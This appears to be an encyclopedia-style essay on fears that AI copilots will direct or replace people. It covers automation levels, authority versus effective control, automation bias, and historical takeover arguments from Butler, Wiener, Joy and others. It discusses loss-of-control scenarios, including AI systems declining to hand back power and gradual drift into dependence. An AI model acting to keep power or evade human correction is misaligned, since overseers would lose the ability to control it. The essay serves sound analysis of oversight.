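# Fears that AI will go from assisting people to directing or replacing them

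## What the fear claims

Many people fear that artificial intelligence (AI), which companies largely sell as an assistant, will end up directing its users or leaving them with nothing useful to do. This fear is popularly summarised as the copilot becoming the pilot. A copilot here is an AI system that its maker presents as an assistant, with the human user in charge, and both GitHub and Microsoft use the word as a product name. The Guardian's John Naughton calls it the tech industry's favourite metaphor, according to Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026), a history of the term. Critics soon reversed the metaphor. The same history describes a 2024 paper by a researcher named Sarkar, "When copilot becomes autopilot", which argued that people were sliding towards ceding control to AI systems.

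People who repeat the slogan do not always mean the same thing. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, is concerned that key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* raises a more personal worry, that individuals who trade independence for convenience will become "passive passengers" in their own lives.

### Three claims under one slogan

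At least three claims travel together here. One concerns direction: AI will in effect set the goals, the options or the decisions, and people will carry them out or approve them. Another concerns obsolescence, meaning that nobody will need people for a given task, or for work in general, or for running society. And some people mean that the change will be permanent, because those who hand over control will find that they cannot take it back. (Researchers call the extreme case loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control and there is no clear way to regain it.)

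Any of these could be true while the other two are false. A courier who follows a phone's instructions for every stop and turn works under a machine's direction, but the company still needs the courier and could go back to paper routes. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators without directing anybody, because the passenger picks the floor, and a building could hire an operator again. Permanence on its own is harder to picture, but suppose that an electricity grid comes to depend on software that balances it faster than any crew could. The engineers keep their jobs and still set the targets, but they can't take over the balancing themselves.

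The claims are connected, though. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might not recover control of collective decisions once AI systems had it. The systems might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from a great many institutions would be costly and complex. AI systems could refuse to hand back power only if they were already directing people. The loss of skills has more to do with obsolescence, since people stop practising what a machine does for them. Removing AI could be costly even if neither of these happened. Permanence therefore remains a concern even for someone who doubts that AI will ever give orders. Nor would AI taking jobs be enough to show that it will run anything.

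### The steps between help and direction

The slogan allows for two positions only, copilot and pilot. Engineers ran into the same either-or thinking half a century ago. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and proposed ten levels of automation. They did so, according to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the condensed version that most people cite. Five of its ten levels, in plain words, are these:

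- Level 1: the computer gives no help, and the human makes every decision and takes every action.
- Level 3: the computer narrows the choice down to a few options.
- Level 5: the computer carries out its own suggestion, but only if the human approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the human a limited time to object, and then goes ahead.
- Level 10: the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

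CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight over Rhode Island that comes close to a pure case of level 5. An AI system from the startup Merlin Labs flew a small Cessna while the test pilot kept his hands off the controls, and the aircraft began turning to a new course when he said "Authorize". At level 6, it would turn unless the pilot objected in time. An attentive pilot might hardly notice the difference, but if the pilot is distracted, the plane stays on course at level 5 and turns at level 6. If AI goes from assisting people to directing them at any single point, this change of default is the obvious candidate.

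There is probably no such point. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power at lower levels of the scale when the computer filters the options and the human has no other way of knowing what they are. A level 3 system that leaves out the best option may determine more of the outcome than a level 6 system whose user is watching closely. Boudreaux calls this agenda control, power over a decision that comes from choosing which options the deciders see. It is hard to detect because people can't notice that an option is missing if they never knew about it.

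A broader objection is that the scale, a single line from human control to full automation, implies that any gain in automation reduces human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that the two are separate dimensions. Surgical robots, for instance, are highly automated and let surgeons make more precise incisions than before. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes a compatible view of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by their own actions. It argues that how far an agent acts without its user is a design decision, and that a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. These arguments establish that better automation need not take control away from anyone, but they leave open whether developers and employers will pay for designs that preserve it,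 which is most of what people fear.

The title of the original table also limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues point out. A job contains thousands of such steps, and a worker may be at level 1 for some of them and level 7 for others. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

### Authority on paper and control in practice

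A person can have formal authority over a system without having much effective control of it. Formal authority is the right to make or overrule a decision. Effective control is the practical ability to understand, change, stop or reverse what a system does. Formal authority is unusually clear in American aviation. Under rule 91.3, as Air Facts Journal notes, only the pilot in command is responsible for a safe flight, and that pilot may break other rules to meet an emergency. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had the same kind of authority. But by Shneiderman's account, the designers of its automated MCAS system believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and nobody trained the pilots to switch to manual override. A pilot who does not know about a system can make little use of the right to override it.

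Four questions help distinguish authority from control if one asks each about both the rules and an ordinary working day.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that human operators specify the goals of most current AI agents, as a passenger names the destination of a driverless car, while the system forms the sub-goals and carries out the plan. This is reassuring when the goal is as specific as a street address, but less so when it is an instruction to make a business more profitable, which leaves nearly everything else for the system to decide.

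Who chooses the options? This is agenda control again, and a rule that gives a person the final decision can easily omit it.

Rules can give people the right to overrule an automated system, but people need time, information and skill to use that right. Sheridan (2014) writes in *Automation as alien* that shutting off the automation is harder than it might seem, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, in some cases much more time than the designers expected.

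A limited ability to overrule an automated system matters much less when someone can easily reverse the outcome. According to Shneiderman, when high-frequency trading algorithms set off market crashes that lost billions of dollars in minutes, managers with adequate logs could often repair the damage. A car's airbag or a patient's pacemaker allows no such correction.

### A worked example: the loan officer

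An imaginary bank decides 1,000 loan applications a month, and its one loan officer has about ten minutes for each. In the first year the officer reads every file and decides, and an AI system drafts the letters. In the second year the AI recommends approval or refusal, and the officer overrules 20% of its recommendations, or 200 a month. In the third year the officer overrules 1%, or 10 a month. In the fourth year the AI decides, and the officer sees only appeals.

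The bank's managers set the goal throughout, say to lend as much as possible while keeping defaults under a limit. The AI takes over setting the options in the second year, when the officer starts working from its recommendation instead of a bare file. The officer has the same right to overrule the AI in the second and third years. Both years are at level 5, and a regulator who read the bank's procedures would find no difference between them. In the fourth year the officer can overrule the AI only when an applicant complains, which leaves out everyone it wrongly approved, since people who get their loan do not appeal. The officer can reverse a refusal if the applicant has not gone elsewhere, but the bank may never recover a bad loan. The bank can return to its first-year arrangement only while it still employs somebody who can judge a file unaided.

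What happened between the second year and the third? Perhaps the AI improved, and the officer rightly found less to correct. Perhaps the officer stopped looking, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is wrong. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, and a steep fall is certainly a reason to investigate. It cannot by itself separate the two explanations. Leaving aside sound recommendations that the officer overrules by mistake,

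overrule rate = error rate × catch rate

where the error rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, and the catch rate is the share of those wrong recommendations that the officer stops. The bank sees only the left-hand side. An overrule rate of 1% fits a very good AI with a fairly careful officer, and it fits a poor AI with an officer who approves almost everything.

The bank can measure the catch rate by planting errors. It could mix 100 wrong recommendations into the officer's queue over several months, and intercept any that the officer approves before a letter or any money goes out. If the officer catches 60, then the ordinary overrule rate of 1% implies that the AI errs in about 1.7% of real cases, or about 17 a month, of which the officer stops 10 and misses 7. If the officer catches only 5, the same 1% implies an error rate of 20%. The AI then makes 200 wrong recommendations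 a month, and the officer stops 10 and signs the other 190. In that case the AI need not have improved at all since the second year, when an officer who caught every error would have overruled 20%. Although the bank still pays someone to sign, it has in practice almost reached its fourth-year arrangement.

Airline simulator training also routinely includes planted faults, but its purpose is to give pilots practice in diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand, according to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* in Communications of the ACM. For the bank's test to be useful, the planted errors would have to resemble the AI's real ones, because an officer who catches absurd recommendations may still miss plausible ones. The officer must also not know which months contain planted errors. A high score would show that the officer has effective control, but not that the bank lends better as a result,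 since an officer who stops many bad recommendations may also stop many good ones. The article also concedes that human oversight does not improve outcomes in every situation, and that machines may be more accurate at some predictive tasks.

### What the word "copilot" promises

The copilot metaphor implies that the person is in charge before anyone has looked at figures like these. An article in Communications of the ACM defends a reading in which the pilot directs the copilot, makes the critical decisions, assigns and withdraws the copilot's duties, and carries the ultimate responsibility. The article describes how AI is intended to act. That seems reasonable enough as a statement of intent, but buyers may well take it as a description of how the product behaves in use.

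The metaphor fits real cockpits imperfectly. AeroXplorer's *The Cockpit's Next Revolution* points out that "captain" and "first officer" are ranks and don't indicate who is flying. A first officer may fly the aircraft while the captain remains in command, so a copilot at the controls is ordinary in aviation, whereas in the slogan it means a seizure of power. A human copilot also helps keep the pilot alert. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets* describes how conversation with a colleague relieves the boredom of watching automated systems, a problem that an AI copilot could make worse. The loan officer's AI has the same drawback, because the more often it is right, the less reason the officer has to keep checking.

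The copilot metaphor also stays the same while products change. Feng and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They find the word "copilot" apt for the lowest level, where the user is an operator in charge at all times. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels, summarizes the highest as one where the user can only monitor. The invented loan officer begins as an operator and is close to being an observer by the fourth year, yet the bank's supplier would not have to stop calling the software a copilot.

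## Early arguments that machines would take charge, 1863–2000

People made versions of all three claims long before AI assistants, or even computers, existed. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier.

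### Butler's contented servants

Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, as the watch descends from bulky medieval clocks. Their usefulness to people shapes them as natural selection shapes animals, and they develop far faster. He saw people giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and supposed that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. People would then be the inferior race, and would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people.

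In his letter, Butler expected the machines to be kind. They would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, so they would look after people as a farmer looks after livestock. He therefore argued that machines would direct people and, if anything, that they would not replace them, since people would still have plenty to do. He also argued that there was no way back. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

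A society that can't live without its machines isn't necessarily governed by them. It depends on wheat too, and few people would say that wheat governs it. Butler's evidence of servitude is that more and more people spend their lives tending machines, but someone who shovels coal into an engine all day is taking orders from the engine's owner.

Butler made a better argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which an imaginary country has destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Three chapters summarise *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded people to do it. It begins with the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, where no observer ignorant of science would have expected consciousness to emerge. The reasoning is that later machines might likewise become conscious, even though present ones are not. The treatise also includes a point missing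 from the letter, that people who use machinery wherever it is profitable do better than those who don't. Nobody has to obey a machine for the process to work, because anyone who stops improving machines loses out to a neighbour who continues.

*Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of science fiction, traces the idea that machines might become conscious and turn on their makers to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The novel's treatise on machines does discuss consciousness, but it gives much more weight to the danger that people will go on serving machines because it suits them. Butler also held another view of machines. In the novel, a rival Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs that extend the people who use them. In a later preface, Butler traces a passage of the novel to a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view, and says that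 this view led him to a theory of life that he considered quite sound.

### Dependence and revolt in fiction

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) depicts complete dependence on a machine. People live alone in underground rooms, where a single worldwide Machine supplies their food, air and conversation, and hardly anyone wants to leave. A Central Committee has formal authority but almost no effective control, and it announces changes without really causing them. By the time the Machine begins to fail, nobody understands the whole of it, so people learn to put up with each fault until the Machine stops and they die. The Machine does not need ambitions of its own for people to become this dependent on it. The story supports the claim that there is no way back from such dependence, because people lose the knowledge they would need.

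Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is the source of the more familiar picture of machines in revolt. A factory sells artificial workers, who take over human labour and then kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Before the revolt, people have stopped working and having children, so the play also contains an argument about human obsolescence that doesn't depend on the killing. The revolt requires robots that want something, and much of the later dispute among computer scientists was about whether a machine could want anything.

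### Turing's forecast

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In a BBC radio talk that year, he allowed that people might keep machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled.

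Turing's argument that machines would come to direct people has a large gap. He gave reasons why machines might become more intelligent than people, but hardly any why the more intelligent party would end up in control. His remark about the power supply even suggests that people could stay in control for some time after machines had become more intelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec and others later tried to supply the missing reasons.

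Turing gave a clearer account of how a machine could outgrow its maker, by learning. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) stresses that a machine in his imitation game, which tries to pass for a human, had to learn to play well. One that engineers had built specifically to pass would not count. Turing thought it was gross cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its makers had already chosen. If that is right, a learning machine's behavior is not simply what somebody put into it. In 1960, two scientists argued about this point in *Science*.

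### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People inferred from this belief that humans would always be able to correct a machine, and many had therefore dismissed Butler's predictions.

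Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts), which Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Such a program gives each legal move a score. In the simplified version that Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, later described, the score combines three features of the game:

score = a × command of squares + b × mobility + c × number of pieces

The program plays the move with the highest score. After some games it reviews its record and changes the weights a, b and c to favour whatever went with winning. Wiener imagines weights of 10, 3 and 2 in place of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move offers only 2 points of command, while another offers 1 of command, 1 of mobility and 2 of pieces. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program chooses the second. With 10, 3 and 2, they score 20 and 17, so it chooses the first. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights,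 but he did not choose the new preference and may not have expected it.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs like this could beat the people who wrote them. He concluded that their makers did not fully control them.

His more original argument would apply even to a machine that people could fully understand, given time. Understanding does take time, and the machine may finish first. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit the wall before the decision to brake has any effect. Nor is it enough to have a brake. A patient with ataxia, a loss of coordination, may have perfectly good muscles and still fall over, because the body does not report its own position. In the same way, people may have a switch that would stop a machine, and not know until too late that they should use it. Wiener's condition for what he too called effective control comes to something like this:

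time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Wiener mostly blamed the speed of machines, but one of his examples suggests that speed is only part of the problem. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Nothing in the factory moves too fast for a human to follow, but the news about unsold bottles arrives late, and maximum production was never quite what the owner wanted. Wiener wrote that where people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure that they have given the machine the purpose they really desire. He feared the same mistake in war. A machine that learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

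Wiener also made a much weaker argument. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters, he argued, and the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines improved. The comparison is weak because Greek slaves already had wishes of their own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would acquire any.

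Samuel's reply appeared in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie" and has no will, he wrote in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel could imagine programs that rewrote their own rules, and even machines that designed better machines, but he thought they would do so only after someone had told them how. To think otherwise was to believe in magic or to believe that human will is an illusion.

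Samuel was right about the slave and the genie. His program had no desire to win or to stay switched on. He could also have complained that Wiener made too much of its victories. Wiener later conceded that Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again with some more instruction and practice. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people also came to exaggerate the one game the program won in a publicised 1962 match against Robert Nealey, and some believed checkers had been solved.

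None of this answers the argument about time. The bottle factory has no will either, and it does exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel's principle that nothing comes out that has not gone in is right about causes, since every move followed from the program and the games it had played, but it does not mean that he could foresee what the program would do. Wiener pointed out that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have beaten it easily. People can lose effective control of a machine just by failing to foresee what it will do, so Wiener had the stronger argument on the question that matters most to the fear that machines will direct people.

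Samuel also made an exception for machines of the "neural net" type, which were then little more than a proposal but later came to include the language models of the 2020s. He accepted that nobody would know their internal connections, so their behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. If such machines ever became practical, he wrote, people would have to look much more closely at the implications than he or Wiener had.

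Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981) acknowledged that computers had far outgrown the limits Wiener set for them in 1952, but still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings.

By the end of his life Wiener was mostly blaming humans as well. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he described the danger as intellectual laziness. If people were so lazy or cowardly that they let machines decide how machines should be used, he said, there would be trouble, and it would be suicide rather than assassination. *God and Golem, Inc.* adds that some people want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision by passing it to a device that they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective. For them a machine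 is the ideal subordinate because it is efficient and never talks back, like the robots that Čapek's factory sells. On this account, a machine only has to be available for such people to let it direct them. Wiener also said in the interview that nobody could now destroy the possibility of using computers, although he thought that people could still decline to use them in a given case. This claim is narrower than Butler's and easier to believe, because people may be able to stop depending on a machine even if the knowledge of how to build it is permanent.

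### Licklider's temporary partnership

In March 1960, two months before Wiener's article, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which described a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his thinking time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs, most of which a computer could take over.

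Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people regarded as their own. A study group working for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not be able to do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider said the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

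The Air Force date was far too early, but the claim that partnership is a stage does not depend on it. That claim supports the prediction that people will become obsolete in intellectual work, but it does not imply that machines will give anyone orders. Licklider described nothing that would preserve the division of labour once computers could also form hypotheses and judge results. He also noticed that some supposed partnerships were not real ones, because the human operators of certain large control systems mainly did what the designers had tried and failed to automate. Each technical advance in such a system further reduces the need for human operators.

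### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought earlier writers were wrong to focus on what machines would be able to do. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, he wanted to see whether people would attribute intelligence to a machine running on prepared prompts, and so moved the debate from machine intelligence to how easily computing technology misleads people. Users attributed a good deal of intelligence to ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

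Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people should not give computers certain decisions, even if computers would make them well. Weizenbaum reasoned that a computer has never had a body or a childhood, so any understanding it reaches will be foreign to human life. He thought some tasks, such as judging a defendant or treating a distressed patient, call for respect and understanding from someone who shares that life, and that replacing the person would be wrong however good the results. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgment.

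Weizenbaum's argument is the only one of the period that no improvement in computers could refute, because it does not depend on a forecast about them. But following it could do serious harm. If a computer did sentence people more fairly than judges do, keeping the judges would mean that some people spent longer in prison than they deserved, for the sake of a human relationship with the court that they might gladly have given up. Weizenbaum also never provided a clear test for which decisions belong on his list. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the book moralistic and incoherent. That seems too harsh, since it is coherent to care who makes a decision as well as how good the decision is, and many people would want a human jury for that reason.

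Weizenbaum also argued in the book that once an organisation has built a computer into enough of its vital parts, nobody can remove it without crippling the whole organisation. But he denied that post-war America had needed computers to survive. In his view, government and business chose to adopt them uncritically, and so built a society that could not run without them.

### Joy and the drift argument

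The best-known statement of how people might slide into such dependence reached a wide audience through Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, is mainly about another danger: that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves out of control, and that small groups might be able to make them. Joy voiced the same concerns at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN, according to Karin (2000). Near the beginning, the essay also quotes a long passage on intelligent machines by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

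Joy considered Kaczynski's crimes murderous and criminally insane, but still saw some merit in his reasoning. That distinction is reasonable, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who made it. Little of the argument was original to Kaczynski. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a scholarly study of the idea that technology escapes human control, already had a section on "technological drift", and much of the rest is in Butler and Wiener.

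The passage begins with the premise that machines can do everything better than people can. Under that premise, either the machines make their own decisions without oversight, or humans keep control of them.

Machines could come to make society's decisions without people deliberately handing them power or the machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. As society grew more complex, the decisions needed to keep it running would become too difficult for humans. The machines would then be in effective control, and people would depend on them so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. This argument supports both the claim that machines would direct people and the claim that their control would be permanent. Samuel's objection does not apply to it, because it does not require machines to want anything.

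If humans keep control, the passage continues, a small elite will hold it. The elite will no longer need anyone else's work, and everyone else will live at its mercy. In this scenario, most people become obsolete even though no machine is in charge.

The drift argument is hard to dismiss because each transfer of a decision is sensible on its own. The argument could also start from a weaker premise. Machines need only be better at the particular decisions people hand over, provided that people then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves.

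The passage has at least two gaps, however. "Better results" implies a standard that someone has to set, so people might go on choosing the goals long after they had stopped making the decisions, which would leave them much more control than the passage allows. Wiener's bottle factory shows how this could fail if nobody could still tell that the standard was wrong. The passage also treats "the machines" as a single block to keep or switch off, as Butler's treatise does in its scenario where every machine vanishes at once and humanity dies out within six weeks. In practice, a society could replace one system at a time, or use one supplier's system to check another's, as long as it kept enough people who could judge the replacements. Keeping them costs money, and the passage assumes that nobody will pay, but airlines do pay for pilots to practise flying by hand in simulators. Drift therefore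 looks like a tendency that people can pay to resist, though much depends on whether competition lets them afford it. Kaczynski's first case leaves out competition, although *Erewhon* had included it in 1872. Competition is also central to later accounts of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over human roles.

When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that humans would merge with robots gradually and would get used to it. Hillis seemed at peace with the idea, but Joy was not. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. His model was the ban on biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before an international convention banned them in 1972. Joy admitted that robotics would be harder to police, because it has obvious commercial uses and companies were doing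 most of the work. The ban is an even weaker precedent for preventing drift. Governments could agree to give up biological weapons partly because the weapons were of little use to them, whereas drift happens as people adopt machines because the machines make better decisions.

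## Machine assistance for pilots, doctors and chess players, 1951–2017

Butler, Wiener and Joy were making forecasts. By the time Joy wrote, machines had been helping pilots, clinicians and chess players for years, and someone in each field had recorded the results.

### Fitts's list

Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, led a group of ten who advised American aviation planners on how people and machines should share the work of air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up what engineers came to call the Fitts list:

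- People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement.
- Machines were better at responding quickly and with steady force, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning from fixed rules, and doing many things at once.

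The obvious way to use the list is to give each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Under that rule, people's share of the work shrinks every time machines improve. The group had compared people only with the machines of 1951, and it admitted that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

Fitts and his colleagues also warned, though not in the list, that watching an automatic system for failures was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They thought that machines should generally monitor people instead. They added that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill at flying by hand. Despite these warnings, airlines later automated their cockpits and had pilots monitor the systems.

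### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement goes wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The most important is taking over when something abnormal happens. Abnormal cases tend to be hard, and operators used to get their practice for them from the routine work that the machine now does.

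Fine control declines early without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while someone out of practice repeatedly overshoots and corrects, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they often use. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and so lacks a current picture of the process.

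After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens, so having the operator just watch and call for help may be less safe than it seems. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The problem is more serious if managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, since the operator then has no good basis for rejecting any particular decision. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer an impossible task, and the imaginary loan officer has much the same one.

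She mainly recommended that operators practise, either by hand for part of each shift or in a simulator. The most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. If so, an employer could automate for years before discovering that its operators lacked those skills.

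Automation can still be worthwhile overall. Bainbridge cited experiments in which people did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, although they controlled a single simple process better by hand.

### Missing what the machine misses

Besides losing practice, people with a machine's help can overlook things they would have noticed without it. *Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

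The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65%.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have to fail on very roughly one event in five before it caused more errors than it prevented. But counting errors is a poor measure in a cockpit, because missing a single event can outweigh catching many others.

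Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. It made no difference to add a second crew member, tell people that they must verify every instruction, or show the word "Verify" on the screen. Students who learned about the bias beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

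In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew computerised cockpits, rather than students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

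### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French safety investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot switched off.

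The copilot who took the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It left its safe range of flight within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, and hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The false airspeed readings that began the emergency had lasted about a minute at most.

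A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the crew never diagnosed the stall. Neither copilot had trained in flight to fly manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so an autopilot presumably did most of the flying.

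This is close to Bainbridge's mechanism, because a rare, hard case fell to people who had not practised for it. It also fits Wiener's condition for effective control, because the crew needed more time to understand the problem than they had. But the stall warning also misled them. It stopped whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so it was silent when the stall was at its worst. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by pulling back up. More practice might not have prevented that response.

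The accident is evidence of missing skill, but it is little evidence that machines take charge, because the autopilot disengaged. One crash also cannot establish that automation makes flying more dangerous. Airline travel became much safer as cockpits became automated, although better engines, navigation and training all contributed.

### Formulas against experts

Pilots need to be able to take over because the autopilot sometimes fails at things that people can do. In clinical psychology, however, the evidence suggested that experts often should not take over, even when they are free to.

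In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared predictions about people that clinicians made by judgement with predictions from formulas that gave each piece of information a fixed weight. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly relevance was defined. They covered outcomes such as success in training, parole violation and recovery from mental illness. In all but one of them, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

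*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinician in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their advantage held whether or not the clinicians were experienced, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

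The formulas could be very simple. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg devised a rule for telling psychosis from neurosis that uses five scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire:

score = (L + Pa + Sc) − (Hy + Pt)

A score of 45 or more indicates psychosis. A patient with 50, 65 and 70 on the scales in the first bracket and 60 and 65 on those in the second scores 185 − 125 = 60, which the rule classifies as psychosis. In a 1989 review in Science, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that this rule classified 70% of 861 patients correctly. Clinicians reading the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician may be tired or may give too much weight to a vivid detail.

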